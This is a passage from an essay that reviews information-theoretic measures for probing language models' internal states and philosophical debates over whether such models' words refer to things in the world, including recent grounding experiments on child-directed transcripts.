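Instead of randomising the labels, Pimentel and colleagues use control functions, which remove information from the states. Their controls keep the identity of the word and discard the rest of the sentence. If c(R) is what remains, the gain is

G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = I(T;R|c(R))

The two forms are equal because R already contains everything in c(R).

They tested a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages. The main control was fastText, which represents each word by the same numbers in every sentence. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the best. BERT beat the control on parts of speech in only five languages: Czech, English, Korean, Marathi and Urdu. The largest gain, in Korean, was 0.27 bits, or 8.8% of the labels' entropy. In Turkish, the estimated gain was −0.13 bits. The data processing inequality rules out a negative gain, so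 the probes must have learned less well from BERT's states than from fastText's.

BERT did better on dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as being its subject or object. It beat fastText in all eleven languages. Its lead was largest in English, at only 12% of the label entropy. But fastText left just 1.00 bit of uncertainty about each English label, and BERT cut that by more than half, to 0.45.

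Zhu and Rudzicz argue that selectivity and gain are nearly equivalent if both use cross-entropy and the randomisation is perfect. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, they found rank correlations of only 0.09 to 0.16 between the two criteria. They consider this close agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within a single criterion gives similar correlations, 0.06 to 0.18. All of these correlations are weak, so a different criterion could easily favour a different probe.

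### Why a trained network has no more information than its input

Pimentel and colleagues' most damaging result is a short theorem. Let S be a sentence and R the series of states that a model computes from it. The states depend on nothing but the sentence, so by the data processing inequality

I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S)

Now suppose that no two sentences produce the same states. Someone with a complete list of sentences and their states could then look up the sentence from the states. This makes the sentence a function of the states, and the inequality also holds in the other direction:

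I(T;S) ≤ I(T;R)

The two quantities must therefore be equal. The states carry exactly as much information about grammar as the raw sentence.

Pimentel and colleagues defended the assumption by arguing that two sentences are vanishingly unlikely to share a state, because sentences can be numbered one by one while the possible states form a continuum. Nikolaou and colleagues have since proved the assumption for standard decoder-only models, even when R is only the state at the last token. The exceptions include models that round their numbers and models that give two words identical embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words at the input). The proof doesn't cover BERT, which is an encoder.

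An untrained network that keeps sentences distinct has as much information about grammar as a trained one. So does a system that gives each sentence its own whole number, an example from *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021). Mutual information therefore can't show whether a network has learned any grammar.

The theorem also undermines the advice to use the strongest probe. With perfect probes, the gain over a control given only the word W would be I(T;S|W), the information that the rest of the sentence adds about the label. This quantity is a property of the language, so it would be the same for any model that represents different sentences differently. As probes improve, their results therefore depend less on BERT. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that researchers should measure how easy information is to extract, though they don't propose a way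 to do it.

### The description length of the labels

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) had already suggested treating probing as a communication problem. Suppose Alice has a model's states and the correct labels, while Bob has only the states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A probe that predicts the labels from the states would let her compress them, but Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so her message must also give him the information he needs to obtain it.

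In the variational code, Alice sends the probe explicitly. With states xᵢ and labels yᵢ, the total length is

L = KL(β‖α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over the probe's parameters θ that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, β is the distribution after training, and E_β is the average over β. The first term is the code length for the probe, which is small if the parameters don't need to be precise. The second is the code length for the labels once Bob has the probe. This is a two-part code, as in the comparison between LOOK-UP and EQUATION.

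The online code, another name for prequential coding, never sends the parameters. Alice sends a small first batch of t₁ labels uncompressed, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. She and Bob both train the same probe on that batch and use it to encode the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θ(next batch of labels | their states)

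The total is short if the probe needs few examples to predict well.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a two-layer probe. Each cell below gives the real task first and the control task second.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (thousands of bits) | Online code (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
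| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On the word embeddings, the probe predicted random labels more accurately than real ones, but the random labels had a much longer description length. At the first layer, the real labels took about 0.09 bits per word to encode and the random ones about 0.5. Voita and Titov also tried ten probe settings on the embeddings. Accuracy wrongly favoured the random labels in eight of them, while description length favoured the real labels in all ten.

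Unlike mutual information, description length distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one. In another experiment, a probe of ELMo's first layer got 97.8% of parts of speech right, and 95.7% when random layers replaced the trained ones above the embeddings. The online code for the labels took 192,000 bits with the trained network and 294,000 with the random one. But it took 462,000 with the embeddings alone. Even random layers made the labels much easier to learn, by mixing in information from neighbouring words, so a code shorter than the one from the embeddings doesn't show that training taught the network grammar.

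Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, object that description length grows without limit as the dataset grows. They propose measuring the information available to a learner that has seen a fixed set d_N of N labelled examples:

I_θ(R→T|d_N) = H_θ(T|d_N) − H_θ(T|R,d_N)

The two terms are the learner's average surprisal at new labels without the state and with it. The result can be negative, as it was for BERT and similar models when the learner had seen very few English dependency labels. The learner picked up chance patterns, so its predictions were worse than if it had ignored the states. With unlimited data and a flexible enough learner, the measure becomes ordinary mutual information again, and the equal-information theorem applies.

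### Reading an encrypted text

The other repair limits the reader's abilities. An encrypted document has as much Shannon information about its topic as the original, because Shannon's theory allows unlimited work, including breaking the code. To someone who can't break it, the document is useless. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), by Xu and colleagues, therefore measures the information available to a stated family V of predictors. If f[X](Y) is the probability that a predictor f gives to the correct answer Y after seeing X, then

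H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) that any f in V achieves

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

where ∅ is an empty input. To estimate this, researchers need to train only two models, one with the input and one without, as *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) explains. If V contains every possible function, usable information is the same as mutual information.

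Suppose the rainy town's newspaper encrypts its forecast as two binary digits. The first comes from a coin toss. The second is the same as the first if the forecast is "dry" and different if it is "rain". Together, the digits carry 0.531 bits about the weather, the same as the plain forecast. But neither digit alone is related to the weather, and a linear probe can only add up their separate contributions. It can do no better than always predicting fifty-fifty, so the digits give it 0 bits of usable information. A probe with a small hidden layer can detect whether the digits match, so it gets all 0.531 bits.

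If a program decrypts the forecast, the usable information for the linear probe rises from 0 to 0.531 bits, while the mutual information stays the same. Xu and colleagues describe such increases as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) denies any violation, because processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is verbal, since the theorem is about Shannon information, and usable information is a different quantity that doesn't have to obey it. A trained network's internal states can therefore have more usable information about grammar than its input does, even if the mutual information is identical.

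Hewitt and colleagues extended the idea to information beyond a baseline. They imagine a state that encodes parts of speech only where the word itself doesn't settle them, as with "love", which can be a noun or a verb. A probe of this state would do worse than a probe of plain word embeddings, because most words aren't ambiguous, and subtracting one score from the other would give a negative result. Conditional probing avoids this by giving the probe the baseline B and the state R together, and comparing it with a probe that has only the baseline:

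I_V(R→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R)

Subtracting the scores of separate linear probes gave ELMo's first layer 0.20 bits more information about part of speech than the word embeddings, and the second layer 0.16 bits more. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so the difference between the layers was about half as large. In RoBERTa, conditional probing showed that part-of-speech information from context persisted in the deeper layers and only the information already available from the embeddings faded, although part-of-speech information as a whole had seemed to fade.

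### The cost of choosing a reader

This repair makes the amount of information depend on the probe, so the encrypted forecast has 0 bits with one probe and 0.531 with another. A family of predictors that ignores its input always gets 0 bits, and an unlimited family gets all the information in the sentence. Enlarging a family that can already ignore its input can raise the number but never lower it, so someone who wants to credit a model with grammar can choose a powerful probe, and a sceptic can choose a weak one. Description length has a milder form of the same problem, because Alice and Bob still have to agree on a type of probe.

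In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) measured how this choice affects comparisons between networks. They scored the similarity of two layers by how well each layer's states could be reconstructed from the other's. They proved that allowing more kinds of reconstruction never lowers the score, then tested this on 12,459 pairs of layers from image models. In every pair, similarity was lowest when they allowed little more than rotations, higher when they also allowed rescaling, and highest when they allowed any linear map plus a shift. They call the choice a "design freedom", since an engineer can choose the kind of reconstruction that suits the application. This works well for engineers, but someone claiming that a model understands something usually has no particular application in mind on which to base the choice.

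Hewitt and colleagues treat the family V of probes as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property. For example, the hypothesis that a network encodes part of speech linearly fails if linear probes recover little while more flexible ones recover a lot. The choice of V is then part of the claim, though this works only if researchers choose V before they see the results.

Another worry is that information becomes subjective. Pimentel and Cotterell quote a 2011 book by the cognitive scientists Gallistel and King, who found the subjectivity of an earlier measure "deeply unsettling". That measure calculated information entirely from a person's own beliefs. Suppose a gambler in the rainy town wrongly believes that a coin toss matches the weather two times in three. According to the gambler's beliefs, seeing the coin provides 0.082 bits about the weather. When the gambler's predictions are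 scored against the actual weather, seeing the coin makes them 0.085 bits worse. Usable information and Pimentel and Cotterell's measure both use actual outcomes, so a reader can miss information but can't gain any from false beliefs.

I think a claim about what a network knows should rest mainly on what its later layers can extract from an internal state. Those layers can apply only a fixed set of operations to the state, and using a linear probe amounts to guessing what those operations can extract. The probe can't show whether the later layers use the information it finds, so testing that requires interventions.

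### Probing in 2026

Control tasks are still in regular use. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November 2026, presents selectivity as the way to check that a probe's accuracy doesn't merely reflect its own capacity. Researchers also design controls for specific shortcuts a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, so they must have picked up something besides position. Their average lead was 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, where a probe's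 score is its chance of ranking a random success above a random failure.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use selectivity to follow 12 properties, from word frequency to grammatical roles, through the training of two small Pythia language models. They also measure how strongly the model's prediction error responds to changes along the directions that a probe reads. This response first peaked before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. But when they dated the response by the point at which half of its total had accumulated, it came first for only four properties in each model. Word frequency remained easy to read from the states even after the models' predictions had moved away from simple word frequencies. They warn that their measure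 doesn't show that a model uses a concept.

In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) applied usable information beyond internal states, to more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. They had GPT-5-mini decide whether to select each product, then measured how much a listing's text helped a fine-tuned Llama model predict the decision. Listings created after ChatGPT's release had 0.143 bits more of this machine-usable information, over 40% of the largest increase possible. In a study with human readers, the listings' usable information hardly changed, so the increase depended on who was reading.

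## Can information measures explain what a word refers to?

A probe can show how many bits an internal state carries about the weather, but only after someone has chosen to test for the weather. A theory of reference has to explain why the state is about the weather. The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to build such a theory from information theory in a 1981 book, *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, points out that Shannon's main quantities are averages, which give only an amount of information. If one message reports a grandmother's stroke and another a daughter's upcoming marriage, one can average the number of bits in the two messages, but not what they report.

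Dretske therefore defines the content of a single signal. A signal r carries the information that s is F if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank if its reading makes this certain and the driver couldn't be certain without it. The connection must also be lawful. A thermometer in one room carries no information about another room that happens to be equally warm, because it would show the same reading if the other room were cold.

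By this standard, a state that matches the weather 90% of the time does not carry the information that it is raining. Dretske requires certainty partly because a lower threshold would let information be lost along a chain of signals. If 90% were enough, the state in the rainy town would carry the information that it is raining, and its noisy copy would carry the information that the state is "rain". But the copy matches the weather only 82% of the time, so it wouldn't carry the information that it is raining. Dretske rules this out with the "xerox principle": if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. Requiring certainty also fits the link between information and knowledge, since someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls can't know without looking that it is red.

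Suppes, in *Probability and information*, calls the requirement of certainty a mistake, and few real signals meet it. Dretske replies that people always treat some background conditions as fixed. A voltmeter's spring could in principle turn to putty, but engineers ignore this when they call the meter reliable. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, answers that some disturbances are too common to ignore, such as children who ring a doorbell and run away.

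### Cat-like dogs

Dretske's definition also doesn't allow for error, since a signal can't carry the information that it is raining unless it is raining. Dretske accepts this for information but not for belief, because people believe false things. He explains false belief by appealing to a learning period, in which teachers show a child birds and other animals and correct the child's answers until a state in the child's head responds to birds. From then on, that state has the role of carrying the information that something is a bird. If an aeroplane later triggers it, the state still means "bird", so the child wrongly believes the aeroplane is a bird.

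But a mistake can be hard to distinguish from a broader meaning. Suppose a camera system at an animal shelter has an internal state, C, that switches on for every cat and also for small dogs that look like cats. Of every 100 animals, 50 are cats, 10 are cat-like dogs and 40 are other dogs. C could mean "cat" and be wrong about the ten cat-like dogs, or it could mean "cat or cat-like dog" and never be wrong. Dretske's definition favours the broader meaning, because C guarantees only that the animal is a cat or a cat-like dog. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and Jerry Fodor gave it its best-known form in 1984.

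A learning period doesn't obviously solve this problem. Suppose the shelter's engineers trained the system only on cats and ordinary dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes Fodor's objection that an unusual case would have triggered the state during training too, if one had turned up. The training therefore fits "cat or cat-like dog" as well as it fits "cat". The engineers no doubt had cats in mind, but relying on that assumes their thoughts already have content, which the theory was supposed to explain. Fodor also objected that nobody can say when learning ends. This is less of a problem for a neural network if its developers fix its parameters before releasing it.

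Scarantino's 2015 theory drops the requirement of certainty. A signal r carries information about s if it changes the probability of s, and the amount is

log₂ [P(s|r) / P(s)]

In the rainy town, the state "rain" raises the probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.9, which is +0.848 bits, and lowers the probability of dry weather from 0.5 to 0.1, which is −2.322 bits. The mutual information is the average of these values over all combinations of signal and outcome, weighted by how often each combination occurs. Here it is 0.531 bits.

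This deals with unreliable signals, but it doesn't choose between the meanings of C:

| What C might mean | Probability beforehand | Probability when C is on | Change in bits | Mutual information with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.737 | 0.610 |
| Cat-like dog | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.737 | 0.079 |
| Cat or cat-like dog | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.737 | 0.971 |

Scarantino's measure gives all three descriptions the same score, because C is always on when any of them applies. Mutual information is highest for the broadest meaning. Scarantino wouldn't choose a single meaning anyway, since in Scarantino's theory a signal's content includes the support it gives to every possible state of affairs. That may be a good description of what an observer can learn from C, but it sets no standard by which C could be wrong.

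### Swapping "cat" and "dog"

Mutual information has a more basic limitation, which takes only a few lines to prove. Let f give every value x of a variable X a new name, with no two values sharing a name. The event f(X) = f(x) is then the same event as X = x, so it has the same probability, both alone and together with any value y of Y. Therefore

I(f(X);Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))] = I(X;Y)

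because the sum contains exactly the same terms under different names.

Suppose the people of a town see 100 pets, some of them in poor light, and name each one:

| | Person says "cat" | Person says "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| The pet is a cat | 54 | 6 |
| The pet is a dog | 4 | 36 |

The words carry 0.512 bits of information about the animals. If we exchange the labels of the two rows, the table describes a town where "cat" usually goes with dogs and "dog" with cats, but the mutual information is still 0.512 bits. Someone who knows only this number can't tell which town it came from. Accuracy would distinguish the two towns, at 90% against 10%, but only someone who already knows what the words refer to can mark each answer right or wrong.

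The swap leaves the average unchanged but changes its separate terms. In the original town, hearing "cat" raises the log probability of a cat by 0.634 bits and lowers that of a dog by 2.536 bits. The table of frequencies therefore contains more information about reference than its mutual information does, but not enough to explain what a word refers to. If a word referred to whatever its use makes more likely, "cat" would also refer to whiskers and cat litter, and "Napoleon" would not refer to Napoleon, because saying his name doesn't make him more likely to be nearby.

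### Adding a history of selection

The height of a column of mercury in a glass tube can depend on both temperature and air pressure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so the same device could serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge. What it measures depends on its function. Teleosemantics applies this idea to minds and says that a state gets its function from its history, so no designer is needed. A heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by doing so. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2023) gives the example of a frog that shoots out its tongue when a fly crosses its field of view. Frogs whose visual detectors tracked flies ate and reproduced. The detector's function is therefore to indicate flies, and it is wrong when it fires at a pellet, even if pellets always set it off.

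History also gives the relation a direction, which mutual information cannot do because it is symmetric. The detector represents flies, rather than flies representing the detector, because selection shaped the detector for what it indicated about flies.

The disjunction problem returns when we choose which function to assign. Suppose some rabbits have neurons that fire at dogs and make the rabbits freeze. Fodor asked why these neurons should mean "dog" and not "dog look-alike", since rabbits that froze at every look-alike would have survived just as well. Other philosophers answered that dogs eat rabbits and look-alikes don't, so the rabbits survived because they avoided dogs. One reply to this answer is that the neurons should then mean something like "predator".

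Fodor's own solution doesn't rely on selection. Foxes in poor light cause thoughts of dogs only because dogs cause them. If dogs stopped causing these thoughts, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still cause them if foxes stopped. For the shelter's camera, this would mean that cat-like dogs switch C on only because cats do. Counting how often C comes on could not confirm this, because the claim is about what would happen if the connections changed. The theory also has trouble with things nobody can tell apart. When people couldn't distinguish the minerals jadeite and nephrite, breaking either one's connection with the word "jade" would have broken the other's. According to the encyclopedia, no solution to the problem is generally accepted.

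### An octopus on the telegraph line

Text triggers every state in a language model, including those that seem to be about cats. In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment to argue that text alone isn't enough for meaning. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk over an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict the messages very well, then cuts the cable and takes B's place. Its small talk fools A. Then a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

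Rhee (2026) explains in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks or bytes, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. In their view, a system trained only on form lacks that relation.

The octopus's situation is a chain from world W to text T to model M. If nothing about the world reaches the model except through the text, the data processing inequality gives

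I(W;M) ≤ I(W;T)

This upper limit is zero only if the text is independent of the world. Suppose A reports the weather each morning with one of two signals, as reliably as the state in the rainy town. The signals carry 0.531 bits about the weather, and an octopus that remembers today's signal has all 0.531 bits. But it may not know which signal means rain. If it has no other clue, it could swap the two interpretations without contradicting anything it has observed. Text can therefore carry information about the world to a reader who can't tell what the information is about.

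The limit on what the octopus can learn from the cable does explain why it can't help with the bear attack. If nobody ever telegraphed anything about how to fight with sticks, the octopus can't have learned it from the messages. The limit doesn't apply to B, because B has handled sticks.

Applied from the other end of the chain, the inequality also gives

I(W;M) ≤ I(T;M)

A model trained on text therefore always has at least as many bits about the text as about the world. The rule that a state refers to whatever it carries the most bits about gives the wrong answer for people, so it can't be used to argue that a language model's states could never be about cats rather than text. Under that rule, people's thoughts about things they see would refer to the pattern of light on the retina, which comes between a cat and the brain just as text comes between a cat and the model.

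### Two conditions for grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask what more a language model would need for its words to refer to things. They start from a 1990 thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which someone tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more symbols. Language models compute with vectors, or lists of numbers, but they face the same problem if those vectors relate only to other vectors. Connecting words to sensory representations, other speakers' representations or a database doesn't solve the problem, because we would still have to explain what those refer to.

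The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for a state to represent something. The state must stand in a suitable causal-informational relation to that thing, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. The first condition alone would be too easy to meet, since every effect carries information about its cause.

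Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models meet the informational condition indirectly, by learning from text written by people who deal with the world. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still have thoughts about it.

For the selection condition, they rely mainly on fine-tuning after the initial training. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the preferred answers more likely. If the raters judge only factual accuracy, the adjustments strengthen states that help the model produce true answers, and these states help by carrying information about the world. Their function is to track facts, just as the function of the frog's detector is to track flies. A model can still make things up, because a state can have a function and sometimes fail to perform it.

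But raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Suppose they compare 1,000 pairs of answers and share a false belief that decides 50 of them. A state that tracks the raters' beliefs leads to the preferred answer all 1,000 times, while one that tracks the truth does so only 950 times. Selection then favours "what raters believe" over "what is true", much as it could have favoured "dog look-alike" over "dog" in the rabbits. Someone who thinks the state's function is to track the truth would have to reply, as with the rabbits, that the state succeeded because the answers were true, but that isn't why it succeeded in those 50 cases.

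Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text can be enough by itself for reference in some subjects. There are far more descriptions than situations, so a model can predict the next word more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. Their main example is a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, whose states track the pieces on the board. But Vafa and colleagues' Othello networks often reconstructed a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the true one. This raises the disjunction problem again, because if training rewards only the prediction of legal moves, a state's function may be to indicate any of the boards that allow them. A reconstruction with the wrong pieces then needn't be a mistake.

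In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model's states may have contents that match no human concept. They also say that connecting a language model to a robot adds nothing to what the model's states can represent. Some newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, learn from images and actions together, so training can select a state because it helps an action succeed in the world.

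### Is the connection only borrowed?

Cojocariu accepts that text carries traces of the world and that training is a real form of selection, but denies that it is the right form. The frog's own survival depends on catching flies, whereas a language model's training rewards acceptable text. When raters check facts, they use their own experience of the world, but the model receives just a score for a piece of writing. On Cojocariu's view, the model's connection to the world comes from the raters.

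Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's detector is coupled to the fly, so it stops responding when the fly disappears. Fires are among the distant causes of a model's states about fire, but putting out a fire doesn't change those states. Suppose settlers take a language model trained on Earth to Mars. Their use of words like "outside" and "heavy" will adapt to the lack of air and the weak gravity, but the model will keep recommending a walk outside for fresh air until someone trains it on Martian text.

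The model's advice would be dangerous, but it could still refer to air, just as a map of Paris is still a map of Paris on Mars. Requiring coupling would also rule out human reference to Napoleon, since nobody alive is coupled to him. Cojocariu's better point is that people first learn some words through direct encounters, as a child learns "cat" from cats, and build the rest of their language on these. On this view, a person can borrow "Napoleon" because some of their other words are already connected to the world, while a language model has only borrowed words. Whether this difference matters depends on whether borrowed words must ultimately rest on the borrower's own experience or can rest on someone else's.

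Cojocariu and the causal theorists also disagree about pictures. Cojocariu says nobody would claim that a photograph of a cat refers to the cat, even though light from the cat produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks equally like both, but it is of Judy because she was in front of the camera. Nothing in the photograph uses the image, so it fails Coelho Mollo and Millière's requirements for representation. But the example shows that causal history can determine which twin a picture is of when resemblance can't.

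### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) hold that other people's experience is enough for a model's words to refer. In Rhee's summary, a model's inputs are words with a history of people using them to refer, not bare strings of symbols. This argument extends the causal-historical account of reference from people to models. Koch (2025) argues that models can inherit the reference of names and some other terms from their training text in a similar way. These accounts use history to explain which words refer to which things, a question mutual information leaves open. In these accounts, "cat" refers to cats because people used it for cats, regardless of how much information the word carries.

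It is less clear whose use of a word determines what it refers to. Suppose an engineer swaps "cat" and "dog" throughout a model's training text and also swaps the two words' initial vectors. If nothing else changes, training produces the same network with those two words swapped. The model then writes that dogs purr. This sentence is true if the history of the training text determines what the model's words refer to, because its "dog" then refers to cats, but false if the use of the English speakers who read it does. The network's internal states carry the same number of bits about cats and dogs as they would have without the swap.

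Rhee accepts inherited reference but considers it incomplete. Inheritance may explain why "Paris" is connected to a city, but not how a model can tell Paris, France, from Paris, Texas. Rhee replaces the single link between a word and a thing with a "referential profile", which includes the descriptions, inferences, uses and corrections that let people keep track of what they are talking about. These leave traces in language, which training turns into numerical relations inside the model that influence what it writes. Rhee calls any resulting reference "derivative" because it comes from people's dealings with the world. The profile helps to explain how a model uses a word, but it can't replace the word's history. In the engineer's swapped text, "dog" has the whole profile that "cat" had before, yet what it refers to is still disputed.

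In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that what a word means depends on speakers' intentions as well as the word's history. Suppose Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see what it is and assumes that she means the equipment. Most people would still say that she was wrong, so her intention helps to determine what "bat" meant. They extend the argument to all words because any set of sounds or marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and even an English speaker may mean a shoe or part of a car by "boot". They conclude that language models' outputs have no meaning because the models have no such intentions.

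People sometimes use an ambiguous word without intending a specific meaning. If Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window and reports this without knowing which kind, her report means whatever the original speaker meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this but think it is rare. They also set aside cases where a model inherits a context-dependent meaning from the user's prompt, such as when a question makes clear that "tall" means tall for a five-year-old. That exception could cover many cases, because chatbots mostly answer questions from people who had a meaning in mind. For the rest, their argument depends on whether anything in a model can function as an intention. A state that makes a model continue a story by mentioning wings rather than a cricket match does select one of the two meanings of "bat", though Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that it is an intention.

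They don't deny that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's outputs. So on their view, an output can carry information about the world without meaning anything, just as tree rings carry information about a tree's age.

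## What have experiments on grounding measured?

Philosophers disagree about what connects a word to the thing it names, so anyone who wants to measure the connection has to choose a quantity to stand for it. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's surprisal at a word falls when the thing it names has just appeared in the scene.

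The researchers used CHILDES, an archive of conversations between young children and adults, in which transcribers also noted what was happening, such as "dog is barking". Their software gave every word two unrelated token numbers, one for the notes and one for speech. "Book" in a note and "book" in speech therefore started out as different to the network as "book" and "giraffe", and it could connect them only by learning from the transcripts. They trained several small networks from random starting values to predict the next token.

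### Surprisal with and without the book

The test covers 100 common nouns, with ten short contexts for each that the networks never saw in training. In one context, a note says that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". In the matched version the note contains "book", and in the mismatched versions it contains one of the other 99 nouns, such as "toy". Either way, the researchers measure the surprisal s of the spoken word "book" as the next token. The grounding information gain for a word v is

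G(v) = average of [s(v | mismatched scene) − s(v | matched scene)]

over all ten contexts and all 99 other nouns.

Suppose a network gives "book" a probability of 1/8 after a note about a book, for a surprisal of 3 bits. After a note about a toy the probability is 1/128, or 7 bits, and after a note about a cup it is 1/512, or 9 bits. If these were the only alternatives, the gain would be

(7 + 9)/2 − 3 = 5 bits

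so the right scene makes the word 2⁵ = 32 times as likely as a typical wrong one does.

Because the gain is a difference, it doesn't show how often the network gets the word right. A network whose surprisal drops from 13 bits to 8 also gains 5 bits, but it gives the correct word a probability of only 1/256. The gain also doesn't show how much the book itself contributed, because the test has no neutral condition, such as a note that mentions none of the nouns. If "book" had a surprisal of 5 bits after such a note, the book would account for only 2 of the 5 bits, and the other 3 would come from toys and cups raising the probability of the wrong word.

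Unlike mutual information, the gain is sensitive to swaps. If someone swapped the scene tokens for "book" and "toy" throughout the training data, the network would learn the new pairing just as well, but its gain for both words would drop to about zero. The gain still depends on an answer key, as accuracy did in the example of the swapped pets, and the researchers fixed that key beforehand by spelling.

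### Across training, layers and architectures

In the transformers and in Mamba-2, a newer design that keeps a running summary of the text, the surprisal of the correct word kept falling during training in matched scenes but levelled off early at a high value in mismatched ones. In the LSTM, an older kind of network, surprisal hardly differed between matched and mismatched scenes. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that an LSTM compresses everything it has read into one state and can't look up an earlier token by its content.

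Wu and colleagues tested whether the networks had only memorised which tokens appear together. For each noun, they counted the 512-token stretches of training text that contained both its scene token and its spoken token, then measured how well the logarithm of that count predicted the noun's gain. In the transformers and Mamba-2, the fit improved sharply at first and then got worse, while the gain kept growing. Wu and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence can't fully explain the gain.

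That conclusion is a bit strong. A note just before the word gets the same weight in the count as one several hundred tokens away, so a finer count might have predicted the gain better. The fit could also get worse simply because rare nouns caught up with common ones, even if the network learned all of them from co-occurrence.

To find where the link forms, Wu and colleagues examined the 12-layer transformer's attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The flow from the scene token to the position just before the spoken word was weak early in training and later peaked in layers 7 to 9. The researchers call a head an "aggregate head" if at least 30% of its influence on the prediction error runs along this path. They then set the output of these heads to zero and compared the effect with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

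| Training step | Aggregate heads (average) | Surprisal, network intact | Surprisal, aggregate heads zeroed | Surprisal, random heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.07 | 9.34 | 9.34 | 9.34 |
| 5,000 | 2.28 | 6.38 | 6.51 | 6.39 |
| 10,000 | 5.09 | 5.30 | 5.86 | 5.29 |
| 20,000 | 6.71 | 4.77 | 5.62 | 4.76 |

If these figures use natural logarithms, as training software usually does, the 0.85 increase in the last row equals 1.2 bits and makes the correct word less than half as likely. Zeroing "gather heads", which collect information at the scene token from the words before it, did no more harm than zeroing random heads.

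Part of this result follows from how the researchers chose the heads. They calculated each head's influence from its attention weights and the gradient of the prediction error, so they selected heads whose attention to the scene token already seemed to matter for the error. The size of the effect and its growth during training are therefore more informative than its existence.

### A piece of the world, or more text?

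The scene tokens are text about the world, written by transcribers who already knew what "book" refers to. When a transcriber saw a book and typed a note, the network received only a number that stands for the typed word. If the transcribers had written their notes in French, the network would learn that "livre" in a note makes "book" more likely in speech. Its gain would be positive, but most people would say that it had learned some translation. Wu and colleagues call the transcripts a proxy and accept that the experiment can be viewed as a study of how models connect symbols with other symbols.

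Another version of the experiment used photographs. DINOv2, a vision network trained on images without text, turned each photograph into a set of vectors, and a 12-layer transformer learned to predict people's questions and answers about the picture. For the mismatched condition, an image generator repainted the part of the picture containing the object. The gain was smaller than with transcripts but also grew during training. The researchers identified heads that drew at least 70% of their influence from the area around the object. Zeroing these heads at the end of training raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while zeroing random heads raised it to 8.11.

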